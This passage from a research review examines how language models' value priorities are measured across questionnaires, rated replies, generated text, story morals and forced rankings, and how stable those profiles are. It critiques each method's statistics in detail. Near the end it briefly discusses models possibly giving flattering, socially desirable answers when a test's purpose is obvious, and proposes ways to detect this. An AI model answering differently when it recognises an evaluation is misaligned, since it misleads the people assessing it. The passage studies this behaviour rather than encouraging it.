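Loewen-Colón and colleagues found that chatbots generally emphasised universalistic and prosocial values. They highlight differences between the models in benevolence, self-direction and adherence to rules, and suggest that organisations could choose a model whose profile suits their needs, though most of the chatbots would still emphasise universalism. Their article names the PVQ-RR as the questionnaire, but Smith School of Business' *the culture clash with AI bots*, an interview with Loewen-Colón, names the Core Values Finder and gives the number of chatbots as nine.

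Models also gave universalism high priority on an older questionnaire, the PVQ-40. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) used this questionnaire and found that Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all gave high priority to self-transcendence, the group of values that contains universalism and benevolence. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which used a different kind of questionnaire item, found that models put less emphasis on tradition, power and achievement.

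The six models that Pellert and colleagues tested are the main exception among those that took the PVQ-RR. All follow the design of BERT, a 2018 model that analyses text and doesn't chat. The researchers left out ChatGPT and the other GPT models because generated answers can vary from run to run and companies may change a model or filter its output without telling anyone. They used open models that other researchers could download and retest.

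Pellert and colleagues tested text classifiers, which can't write down a rating from 1 to 6. They instead gave each model one item at a time with the possible answers, and the model calculated the probability that each answer followed from the item. The researchers then combined these probabilities into scores for the ten values.

Most of the models scored low on most values. DistilRoBERTa scored higher on hedonism and stimulation, and to some extent on benevolence. DeBERTa's highest value was achievement, on which it scored high. That score was noticeably higher when the items said "he" than when they said "she". Two of the other models hardly distinguished between the ten values.

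Centred scores can't be low on nearly everything, so the study's charts must reflect both which values the models preferred and how strongly they endorsed the portraits overall. A model that assigns high probability to "not like me" for most items may still clearly prioritise some values over others, but its scores are not comparable with the centred scores from Rozen and colleagues.

On a questionnaire about moral norms, the same models also put more weight than politically moderate Americans on respect for authority, loyalty to one's group and purity, which conservatives tend to emphasise. The low ranking that chatbots give tradition would suggest nearly the opposite. These models had not gone through alignment tuning, and they also answered in a different way. Either may explain the difference, and the study can't separate the two.

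### A study of 106 models with other questions

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 closed and 83 open models, far more than any other study in this group. They used 242 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which about 95,000 people answered between 2017 and 2022. The questions cover religion, politics, economics and social life, and each has a fixed scale of answers.

Each model answered 242 questions in each of 625 invented situations, for a total of 151,250 queries per model. The situations covered every combination of five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers converted the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values, and scored the human respondents on the same values. Because the prompts describe a person's circumstances, a profile built from all of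 them is an average over many situations, not a default profile.

The results differ sharply from those of the PVQ-RR. The study lists the top three values of 22 models, and stimulation is first in 11 of them, including all six GPT models. Self-direction is in the top three for 12 models, achievement and hedonism for 11 each, and universalism for only eight. In the answers that Rozen and colleagues collected under a name at temperature 0, stimulation had a negative score in all six models, and GPT-4 ranked it 15th out of 19.

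Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models share a narrow, idealised set of values outside the range of human populations. They treated each profile as a point with ten coordinates, one for each value, and calculated its straight-line distance from the human average. They compared these distances with the average distance between people, 0.527, and found that 20 of the 22 models were further than that from the human average. GPT-4o was at 0.95, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest away, at 1.51. The two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.61.

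The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types. Ten of the 22 models, including all six from the GPT family, were closest to the "Dynamic Challenger", which makes up about a tenth of the respondents. On a scale from 0 to 1, this type scores 0.85 on stimulation, 0.69 on power and 0.65 on self-direction. None of those ten models has power among its own top three values. They can be closest to this type because of stimulation and self-direction, even if they score much lower on power, so the match need not contradict the finding that chatbots reject power.

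A more basic problem is that the "power" score probably measures something other than power. On this measure, the average person ranks universalism first, power second and conformity third. On Schwartz's questionnaires, people consistently rank power at or near the bottom, and World Values Survey respondents are very unlikely to have the reverse priorities.

The way the researchers assigned questions to values may explain this. They had five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) label each question with the values it involved, and used the labels that a majority of the models gave. All five labeled the question of how important friends are in a person's life with stimulation and conformity. Schwartz's theory would put friendship under benevolence. Stimulation and conformity also belong to opposing groups on the circle, so a person who says that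 friends are very important scores higher on two values that should conflict.

The five models probably learned from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistake in a unanimous vote, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a sign of high confidence. Four of the five are also among the 22 models with published profiles, so they helped define the scale used to measure them. A stronger test would have people answer both the survey questions and the PVQ-RR, and check whether the two sets of scores agree.

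"Very important" counts as 1, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. A respondent's score for a value is the average over all the questions assigned to it. Another difficulty is that the method does not centre these scores, so a respondent who agrees strongly with many questions can score high on all ten values. One of the five human types, about a quarter of the respondents, scores low on all ten. Those people may simply have avoided the top of the scale.

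The distances are open to the same doubt. If a model scored 0.3 higher than people on every value, its priorities would be in exactly the human order, but its distance from the human average would be

√(10 × 0.3²) = 0.95

That is the distance reported for GPT-4o. A uniform shift is only one of many ways to produce it, and the study doesn't show that it happened. But about 92 per cent of the squared distance between models and human populations comes from differences in their averages, and the rest from differences in spread, so a general tendency to agree more could account for much of the distance.

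The descriptions of the human types are also inconsistent. The text describes the largest type, the "Curious Idealist", as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the table lists its top values as power, universalism and conformity. For the "Driven Achiever", the text lists power and self-direction, but the table lists universalism, tradition and conformity. The text and table agree on the "Dynamic Challenger", but the errors elsewhere are a reason to be cautious about what the types mean.

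Comparing models and people within this study avoids some of these problems, because the same questions and scoring apply to both. Power ranks second for the average person but is in the top three of only one of the 22 models, which is consistent with models giving power less priority than people do. The comparison doesn't similarly support high universalism, which ranks first for the average person but first in only two models, Doubao 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Low power therefore has some support from both kinds of question, while the evidence for high universalism comes from questionnaires designed to measure Schwartz's values. The portraits deserve more weight on universalism because of how the survey questions were matched to values.

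Better matching would still leave open whether any human questionnaire suits a language model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scales written for people may miss features of a model that have no human counterpart. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) go further in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*. Based on text that models generate, they argue that questionnaires such as the PVQ give a misleading picture of the models.

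The strongest questionnaire evidence that models rank power low and universalism high is also fairly old. Rozen and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the newest of their six models came out in summer 2024. Loewen-Colón and colleagues published their results in May 2025. Of these studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues includes a model from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6. Its top three values were achievement, stimulation and conformity, which fit neither side of the tilt. Its answers also varied more than those of any other model in the list, so that ranking may depend heavily on the situations in the prompts.

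## Value priorities in everyday answers, forced rankings and decisions

A questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may not reliably predict the advice it gives. Han and colleagues note that the standard questionnaires probably appear in models' training text, so models may repeat answers from it. Many questionnaire items are also abstract, while users ask models about concrete problems.

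Some models rate almost every value equally highly. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-40 to 17 models and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral-7B (version 0.1) and Qwen1.5-1.8B each scored 0.83, equivalent to a rating of 5 ("like me") on the six-point scale, on nine of the ten values, including both power and benevolence. After centring, the profiles of these two models are almost flat.

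Researchers have therefore looked for priorities in the replies models approve of, the text they write and the lessons they draw from stories. Two of these studies published scores for all ten values, and in both, nearly every model ranked universalism above power and self-direction above tradition. The rest of the order varies greatly with the method, and power is often no longer last.

### Rating replies to everyday questions

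Han and colleagues built their test, Value Portrait, from 104 real questions. They took 26 from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each question, which gave 520 question-reply pairs.

The researchers inferred which values each reply reflects from participants' own values instead of labelling the text. About 46 participants rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, then filled in the PVQ-21 values questionnaire. A reply became an item for security, for example, if participants who scored higher on security tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts. The correlation had to be at least 0.3 and statistically significant, and one reply could count towards several values.

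One user, for example, asked how to deal with boredom without spending money on impulse. A reply suggested free adventures such as urban exploration and geocaching. Participants who liked this reply tended to score higher on hedonism (a correlation of 0.35) and lower on security (−0.34), so the reply became an item for hedonism.

In early 2025, 44 models rated the same replies. Each model answered at temperature 0, with three wordings of the prompt and two orders of the answer options. The researchers averaged the ratings for each value's items, then centred the averages.

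The table averages the published scores of 33 models. It leaves out three families of open models that were included mainly to compare model sizes. The last column gives the human ranking from the international PVQ-RR data.

| Value | Average score of 33 models | Rank in models | Rank in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Security | 0.29 | 3 | 3 |
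| Universalism | 0.29 | 4 | 4 |
| Conformity | 0.06 | 5 | 8 |
| Stimulation | 0.04 | 6 | 7 |
| Hedonism | −0.10 | 7 | 5 |
| Power | −0.17 | 8 | 10 |
| Achievement | −0.28 | 9 | 6 |
| Tradition | −0.34 | 10 | 9 |

Han and colleagues report that language models give high priority to benevolence, security and self-direction, and low priority to tradition, power and achievement. They don't list universalism among the high values, but its average is almost the same as security's. The models' four highest values are also the four that people rank highest, in the same order, but models rank achievement ninth and people rank it sixth.

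Universalism scored above power in 30 of the 33 models, and self-direction scored above tradition in 31. But power was the lowest value only in Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Tradition was lowest in 17 models and achievement in 13, including one where it tied with hedonism. When Rozen and colleagues gave six models the PVQ-RR, power came last in all six, far below every other value.

The items may explain much of this change, because Value Portrait has none as blunt as the questionnaire's portraits for power. One item answers the question "What is love?" by describing love as emotional connection, shared experiences and dedication. Participants who valued power tended to like this answer (0.33), and those who valued benevolence tended not to (−0.31). A model that approves of this harmless definition therefore scores higher on power.

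Some of the links between replies and values are probably accidental. With 520 replies and ten values, there were 5,200 correlations to test, and 549 passed. When 46 people rate a reply, a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction arises by chance about 4.3% of the time. If no reply had anything to do with any value, the expected number passing would still be

5,200 × 0.043 ≈ 220

Chance could therefore account for up to two-fifths of the links. Han and colleagues defend the items by showing that when a reply correlated with two values in the same direction, the values were usually close on Schwartz's circle. They were 1.59 steps apart on average, compared with 3.54 for values that correlated in opposite directions. But participants who hold one value also tend to hold its neighbours on the circle, so a reply that correlated with benevolence by chance would often correlate with universalism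 too.

Accidental items would mostly add noise and pull a model's scores towards zero. They are more likely to hide a preference than to create the same one in 30 models. The models may therefore give power even less weight than its small scores suggest, and the order at the top of the table is harder to dismiss as noise.

The result for security seems to contradict the study of four chatbots from 2023, in which Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 scored below people on security. They seem to conflict partly because that study compared the models' scores with people's, while this result ranks a model's values against each other. People also rank security third, so a model can rank it third and still give it less weight than they do.

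The content also differs. Security on the PVQ-RR includes the wish for a strong state, while Value Portrait's questions are mostly about relationships, family and personal problems, where a concern for security would usually appear as caution. An assistant that prefers careful advice can therefore score high on Value Portrait's security items without favoring a strong state.

A human baseline on the same items would settle whether the models value security more than people do, and the 681 participants who rated the replies could supply one. Han and colleagues instead compared the models with people using answers to the European Social Survey, which measures values with different items.

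Some models barely distinguished between the values. All ten of Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores fell between −0.03 and 0.07. Models that reasoned step by step before answering showed stronger preferences. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for benevolence rose from 0.65 to 0.95 and its score for universalism from 0.32 to 0.47. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored higher on both, though its universalism score rose by only 0.03. Han and colleagues speculate that reasoning reinforces ethical preferences. With reasoning, the score for security rose in Claude but fell in Gemini.

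Value Portrait uses concrete advice instead of abstract portraits, but it still relies on models' self-ratings. A model may give a high rating to a reply it would never write, or rate a reply as unlike its own thoughts and then give a user similar advice.

### Reading values from what models write

Ye and colleagues developed a method for scoring the text itself, called Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). They told GPT-4o to write five open questions for each value and to favour dilemmas. In one question for self-direction, the respondent has a different vision for a project from the rest of the team and must choose whether to follow it or accept the team's plan, and explain why.

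The 17 models answered in their own words. Another language model then broke the answers into short statements that make sense on their own, such as the belief that everyone deserves equal rights. ValueLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that the researchers trained to recognise values, judged whether each statement was relevant to a value and whether it supported or opposed it. The score of a relevant statement is

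w = p(support) − p(oppose)

where p is the probability that ValueLlama gives to each judgement. A model's score for a value is the average of w over its relevant statements, so it can range from −1 to 1. On 200 test items, ValueLlama was right about relevance 90.0% of the time and about support or opposition 91.5% of the time. Those items came from questionnaires, which tend to express values more cleanly than ordinary text.

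The researchers also measured the same models with the PVQ-40 and with ValueBench, which rewrites questionnaire statements as requests for advice ("Should I believe that ...?") and has a language model grade how far each answer leans towards yes. GPT-4 Turbo's scores depended heavily on the method.

| Value | Self-rating (0 to 1) | ValueBench (0 to 10) | GPV (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.88 | 9.75 | 0.93 |
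| Self-direction | 0.88 | 10.00 | 0.70 |
| Universalism | 0.78 | 9.33 | 0.92 |
| Achievement | 0.75 | 4.75 | 0.97 |
| Security | 0.70 | 9.40 | 0.77 |
| Hedonism | 0.61 | 6.33 | 0.31 |
| Conformity | 0.50 | 6.75 | −0.33 |
| Stimulation | 0.39 | 6.33 | 0.97 |
| Tradition | 0.33 | 7.25 | −0.09 |
| Power | 0.17 | 3.33 | −0.24 |

All three methods put universalism far above power and self-direction above tradition, but otherwise they agree poorly. Achievement and stimulation share first place on GPV, but stimulation is eighth in the self-ratings and achievement is ninth on ValueBench. The rank correlation is 0.70 between the self-ratings and ValueBench, 0.49 between the self-ratings and GPV, and only 0.09 between ValueBench and GPV, even though ValueBench and GPV both score answers that the model wrote freely.

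All 17 models showed the same pattern on GPV, scoring higher on universalism than on power and higher on self-direction than on tradition. Benevolence had the highest average (0.94), followed by achievement (0.92), stimulation (0.83) and universalism (0.81). The lowest averages were for conformity (−0.41), power (−0.21) and tradition (−0.07).

A high priority for achievement conflicts with the results of both Value Portrait and the 2023 chatbot study, possibly because "achievement" can mean different things. ValueBench includes achievement items from a second questionnaire designed for humans, the Life Values Inventory. GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.75 on the PVQ-40's achievement items and 9.67 on the inventory's. A model may readily recommend doing a job well but discourage the wish to impress others, which one of Schwartz's portraits includes. Its achievement score would then depend on which of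 the two the items describe.

GPV scores are also a weak guide to priorities, because they measure how consistently a model supports a value when it comes up. A model that made three statements in favour of tradition and 300 in favour of achievement could score close to 1 on both. In this study, ValueLlama made 19,910 judgements that a statement supported or opposed one of the ten values. Of these, 7,188 were about achievement and only 201, or about 12 per model, were about power. That small number may help explain why power scores ranged from −0.59 in Gemma 7B to 0.45 in Qwen1.5-1.8B.

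Ye and colleagues applied GPV to 791 blogs and found that conformity averaged about −0.42 for men and −0.41 for women, close to the 17 models' average of −0.41. This suggests that low conformity on GPV doesn't indicate a difference between models and people, though the match may be partly luck because blog posts and answers to dilemmas are very different kinds of text.

The researchers also used the blogs to compare GPV with an older tool that counts words associated with each value. If both tools measure the same thing, a blog that scores high on one should score high on the other. For the four higher-order values, the correlations were between 0.04 and 0.09. With 791 blogs, anything below about 0.07 is hard to distinguish from zero, and only self-enhancement exceeded that. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are not strong and argue that word counts miss context. That is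 true, but the comparison then offers little support for either tool.

Their main argument for GPV is that its scores fit Schwartz's circle. Across the 17 models, neighbouring values rose together and opposing values moved apart. In the self-ratings, nearly all values rose together, and centring the scores did not produce the expected pattern. The researchers suggest that ValueLlama's measurements are more coherent because it learned during training how the values relate. If so, some of the structure comes from ValueLlama itself, and the fit is weaker evidence about the 17 models than it seems.

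### The lessons that models draw from stories

Value Portrait and GPV don't show how people would score on the task the models were given. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared people and models directly by asking both for the moral of the same stories. The moral a reader draws can reveal a priority that nobody asked about. Wu and Piper point out that one reader of the fable in which a hardworking ant refuses to feed a grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, while another may conclude that those with resources should share them.

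The researchers chose 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different main languages, and translated a plot summary of each into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for every summary in every language, for a total of 588. The comparison of values also used 392 morals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers prompted the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country, so the results do not show a default profile in the strict sense.

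GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled all the morals, including their own, with any of Schwartz's ten values that applied. Whichever model did the labelling, security and benevolence appeared more often in the models' morals than in the human ones. Power, achievement and hedonism appeared less often. Wu and Piper conclude that models favour widely shared values and neglect the rarer or more contested ones.

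Part of the excess comes from the way models write. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals but in only 2.6% of the models' morals. People wrote things like "Fate takes strange paths", which fits no value on the circle. So 64.1% of human morals and 97.4% of the models' morals had at least one label. If benevolence were equally common among the labelled morals of both groups, it would still appear

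97.4 ÷ 64.1 ≈ 1.5

times as often in the models' morals as a whole. With Gemini as the labeller, the same ratio is only about 1.05, because Gemini found a value in almost everything. The order of the differences between people and models was the same with both labellers, so explicit wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

The lower counts for power, achievement and hedonism are stronger evidence, because models' morals received more labels overall, which should have raised these counts too. This result supports the low scores for power in the questionnaires, and it comes from a very different task with a real human comparison. It also agrees with the low achievement scores in Value Portrait and the 2023 study, and makes GPV's high achievement score look more like a product of its method.

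Security is above the human level here but was mostly below it in 2023. As in Value Portrait, the setting may matter, since a story about people who come to harm lends itself to a lesson about caution. Wu and Piper do not single out universalism as over-represented, so their study adds little support for the claim that models give it more weight than people do.

Wu and Piper removed about 12% of the human morals because they closely resembled AI-written ones and might have come from a chatbot. If people did write some of them, removing them would make the human morals look less like the models' than they really are. Restoring them did not change the direction of the results on similarity in meaning. The sample of 14 novels is also small, and a different set could give more openings for morals about power or tradition.

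### How labelling errors change a profile

Both GPV and the story study depend on language models to recognise values in text. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this ability on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. They included a text only if ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini independently chose the same main value. The two models agreed on 14,516 of the 43,165 texts they both labelled, about a third, though GPT-4.1-mini could also answer that a text expressed no value.

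Twenty models then named the value that each text expressed most clearly. They chose the reference label 68.3% of the time, and it was among their top three choices 89.2% of the time. When they were wrong, they chose a neighbouring value on the circle 50.9% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected from each model's general labelling habits.

Some of the confusions ran almost entirely in one direction:

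| Text expresses | Models chose instead | Rate | Rate in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

In these errors, models classified texts about fairness for everyone as being about kindness to particular people, and texts about inherited customs as being about obedience. They correctly identified only 47.5% of the universalism texts, the lowest figure for any value, compared with 81.8% of the benevolence texts.

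The labeller's errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 20 of 100 texts express universalism and 15 express benevolence. At the rates in the table, the labeller would mislabel about 5.9 of the universalism texts as benevolence and about 0.4 of the benevolence texts as universalism. With no other errors, it would count 14.5 texts for universalism and 20.5 for benevolence, wrongly ranking benevolence first.

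This kind of bias could contribute to how prominent benevolence is in the story morals. But the rates don't carry over directly, because the 20 models had to choose a single main value, while Wu and Piper's labellers could assign both. ValueLlama also judges each value separately in GPV. Value Portrait avoids the problem by using the values of human raters, and benevolence still scored well above universalism there, so mislabelling probably isn't the whole explanation.

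Combining universalism and benevolence as self-transcendence removes most of this confusion, but the models' labels are still skewed towards openness to change and away from conservation. In the 1,000 texts, openness to change made up about 30% of the reference labels and 35% of the models' labels, while conservation made up 29.9% and 26.9%. This skew would make text look somewhat more open to change and less conservative than it was, which is the direction of the tilt.

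The texts were often ambiguous. Two people labelled each one and chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. But ambiguity does not explain most of the models' errors. On the 611 texts for which both people confirmed the reference label, the models' accuracy rose only to 70.6%, and all the main confusions remained. The models also varied widely. Gemma-4-26B was right about 86% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

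Even perfect agreement on labels would not show that people who hold a value agree with the replies labelled as expressing it. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies that expressed a chosen value, then checked whether people who held that value agreed with the replies. Only nine of 80 replies passed. The reply meant to express power advised a lonely person to join influential circles to gain status. A plain suggestion to contact family, old friends or colleagues appealed more to people who valued power.

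They also tested 20 items from each of two existing collections of labelled text. The labels matched the values of the people who agreed with the items for one item in the first collection and two in the second. With 40 raters per item, the test would miss many weak links. Still, the results suggest that labelling a text as benevolent records how it sounds to a reader, and that people who value benevolence may not be the ones who would say it.

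### Forcing a choice between values

Several values can tie for first place on a rating scale, as six did when GPT-4 answered the PVQ-RR under a name. GPV has a similar problem. Of its 17 models, 15 scored at least 0.9 on benevolence and 13 on achievement.

A forced ranking prevents such ties. In a Q-sort, a method from psychology, respondents sort statements into piles from least to most like them, and each pile has a fixed number of places. If the top pile had room for six of the 57 PVQ-RR portraits, GPT-4 could not put all 18 portraits for its top six values there. It would have to rank tolerance against independent thought. Every respondent also gives the same number of high and low scores, so the scores don't need centring to correct for some people or models rating everything higher than others.

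The quotas force a respondent who is indifferent between two statements to put one higher, and a single sort cannot show whether the order reflects a preference or an arbitrary choice. Ranks also hide strength, since the respondent may detest a portrait in the lowest pile or merely find it the least appealing of many good ones. Because places are limited, a model that ranks statements about power lowest automatically moves other statements up, just as low power ratings raise the other centred scores. A Q-sort is therefore best at showing a model's own order of values. Showing that this order differs from people's would require people to sort the same statements.

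### Whether stated values predict behaviour

Ye and colleagues tested whether value scores could predict how safe a model is. They trained a simple classifier to pick the safer of two models from their value scores, judging safety by the 17 models' results on SALAD-Bench, which tests how safely models respond to harmful requests. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the value scores | Correct predictions |
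|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 56.7% (± 26.0) |
| ValueBench | 67.8% (± 20.6) |
| GPV | 85.6% (± 14.1) |

Self-ratings did hardly better than guessing, even though the table shows each method's result under the theory of values that suited it best. GPV did best with the cultural dimensions of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. With Schwartz's ten values, it was right 73% of the time. The uncertainty is large because each round of testing used only four models, or six pairs.

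GPV also had an advantage in this test because its scores came from the models' answers to 100 prompts from the same safety project, so it predicted how models respond to harmful requests partly from how they had responded to similar ones. The self-ratings came from a questionnaire that does not mention such requests. The result shows that a sample of behaviour predicts similar behaviour better than a self-description does, as one would also expect of people.

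Fifteen models completed both the PVQ-40 and GPV, so their published scores for power can be compared more directly. Once the self-ratings are centred, a model's self-rated power correlates with its GPV score for power at about 0.36. With 15 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance. This one comes largely from three small Qwen models, which had the highest GPV scores for power. The scores neither establish nor rule out a link between what models report about power and what they write about it.

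GPV does not quite measure decisions either. Many of its questions ask the model to choose, but the method scores every statement in the answer and does not record the choice. If a model wrote at length about the importance of original ideas and then recommended accepting the team's plan, GPV would probably report strong support for self-direction, even though the recommendation went against that value.

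Testing whether models' choices match their stated values requires recording the choices. Chetvergov and colleagues mention two benchmarks, INVP on priorities in social decisions and ValueActionLens on the gap between values and actions. A high rate of agreement in such tests can mislead. Suppose that ten models all rate universalism above power and that each chooses the universalist option in 90 of 100 dilemmas. Their stated priorities match their choices 90% of the time, but someone who guessed "universalism" every time without seeing the ratings would also be right 90% of the time.

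The chatbots never differed on the two mental-health dilemmas in the 2023 study, which are an extreme case. The ratings are useful only if models that rate power higher also choose it more often than models that rate it lower. Testing this requires models with different value profiles and many dilemmas for each pair of values, including some where the case for power or tradition is stronger. For instance, a dilemma about a doctor who has to take charge in an emergency would give a model a good reason to favour authority, which the questionnaire's portraits do not.

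## How stable the profile is across repetitions, prompts, roles and languages

A model's value profile can be stable in some ways but not others. The model might give the same answers when a prompt is repeated, but change many of them when the questions are reworded. It might keep the same priorities under new wording, but lose them when the prompt assigns it a role. Its answers might also be identical across repetitions but less consistent with each other than a person's, for example if it rated two portraits of the same value very differently.

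The prompt can greatly change how a model ranks values. GPT-4 ranked benevolence-caring tied for first of 19 values when it answered under a surname, but 18th when the prompt gave it no name. Whether such a large swing is typical depends on the model and on which kind of stability researchers measure.

### Asking the same question again

In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small models every PVQ-40 question ten times. The models also picked a value and an action in each of 1,613 short scenarios, which offered two options that served conflicting values. The flip rate is the percentage of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once in ten attempts.

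| Model | Flip rate, PVQ-40 ratings | Flip rate, choice of value | Flip rate, choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 34.1% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A flip rate can make a model look more erratic than it is. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of ten answers differs from the rest is about

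1 − p¹⁰

A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would therefore flip on 65% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate of 52.5% would fit a model that gives its usual answer about 93% of the time. The measure also counts a change from 5 to 6 the same as a change from 1 to 6, so it can't show whether the order of the values changed.

GLM4-9B changed its rating of every portrait in the questionnaire at least once but never changed its decision in a scenario. Du and colleagues suspect this is because the questionnaire offers six ratings and each scenario only two choices. Neighbouring ratings also mean nearly the same thing, so a model can move between "somewhat like me" and "like me" without really changing its priorities.

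Mistral-7B never changed a rating, a flip rate of zero. This shows that its answers had very little randomness, but not that the model holds the values it reported. A program that printed "4" for every portrait would have the same flip rate.

Newer models also differ widely in how consistent their answers are when a task is repeated. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements by priority, ten times at each of two temperatures. A program then sorted the ranked statements into nine piles of fixed size, as in a Q-sort. The table shows the average correlation between repeated sorts for seven of the models, where 1 means identical sorts.

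| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.1's answers were less consistent across repetitions than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so newer models aren't necessarily more stable. Answers sometimes differed even at temperature 0. Ranking 140 statements involves many close choices, and a small difference early in the list can change what follows.

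Zheng and colleagues stress that a model can repeat the same order consistently without that order resembling a human one. They had 35 people from 22 countries sort the principles, and summarised the human sorts as three typical viewpoints. No model's average order correlated above 0.33 with any of the three, and the median of the models' highest correlations was 0.14. Agreement was much stronger on the PVQ-RR, where rank correlations with people often passed 0.8. The Q-sort is a harder test because a respondent has to order 140 separate principles, while the PVQ-RR averages three items into each of 19 values.

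The researchers' main measure of similarity to humans compares how the statements relate to each other in human and model sorts. GPT-5.1 scored 0.37 at temperature 0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.07, so the less repeatable model looked more human. But the researchers infer these relationships for each model from the differences between its ten runs. When the runs hardly differ, there is little to analyse, and the researchers could not calculate a score for either small Qwen model. A low score for a very repeatable model is therefore weak evidence about its priorities.

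### Rewording, reformatting and translating the questions

Du and colleagues also made small changes to the questions. They had another model write five paraphrases of each one, misspelled one to four words, or altered the answer options. They then checked how often a model's answer matched its most common answer to the original question.

Mistral-7B, which had never changed a rating on repetition, kept only 20.5% of its PVQ-40 ratings after such changes to the prompt. Picking one of the six ratings at random would match about 17% of the time. This is the clearest sign that a model can repeat its answers perfectly even when they depend heavily on the exact text of the prompt.

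The figure doesn't show how much the model's priorities changed, because centring would remove any shift that affected all the ratings equally. Checking the order of the ten values would have been more informative.

The order of the options can also determine which one a model chooses. In the scenarios, Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever option came second. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two options, it made the same choice only 33% of the time for values and 36% for actions, compared with 50% by chance. When they changed only the labels, from numbers to letters or the reverse, about 87% of its choices stayed the same. If a study always listed the universalist option second, this model would appear to have a strong preference for universalism.

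Zheng and colleagues tried rewording on GPT-5.1, with three sorts per prompt. The average order under different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Some of that disagreement must come from ordinary randomness, since GPT-5.1 didn't repeat itself well even with one prompt. If r is the correlation between single runs and each average contains k runs, two averages should correlate at about

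kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

when wording makes no difference. With r at 0.48 and k at 3, this gives 0.74. The observed correlations are far below that, so the wording itself had a large effect. However, this was a small check on the least repeatable of the 12 models, and the others may be less sensitive.

Rozen and colleagues normally showed all 57 portraits at once, but they also gave the two Llama models the portraits in sequence, with an answer after each. This significantly changed how closely Llama 3.1 70B's ranking matched the human one under the plain prompt, but made no significant difference to Llama 3.1 8B under value anchoring. Neither format consistently brought the models closer to people.

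Results across the wider field are mixed. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, reports that Moore and colleagues (2024) found consistent value orientations across paraphrases, related questions, translations and answer formats, but less consistency on controversial topics. Other studies in the review found that small changes in wording or option order could systematically shift the answers. These findings may conflict less than they seem, because a model can lean the same way on an issue while its exact rating changes.

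Evidence about how language affects the ranking of Schwartz's values is particularly limited. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on English prompts, and the 140 statements in the Q-sort study were also in English. A model answering in Chinese might move towards the priorities of Chinese respondents, for instance by ranking societal security higher, or its ranking might change at random. Researchers could test this by repeating the questionnaire in each language and checking whether the ranking shifts in the same direction every time.

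Consistent answers can also come from a consistent bias. People often answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Alignment tuning rewards replies that people approve of, so a model may do something similar. Rewording a portrait might not expose this bias, because a wish to command others sounds unattractive in most wordings.

Forced ranking wouldn't remove this bias towards flattering answers, since a model could still put the least flattering statements at the bottom. Showing portraits one at a time might reduce it if a full questionnaire makes it more obvious that the model's values are being tested. The comparison with the Llama models doesn't show whether this works, because it measured how closely their rankings matched people's, not how desirable their answers were. Researchers could test for the bias by having people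 rate how good each answer makes a respondent look, then checking whether models favour higher-rated answers more when the purpose of the test is obvious.

### Answering after an unrelated conversation

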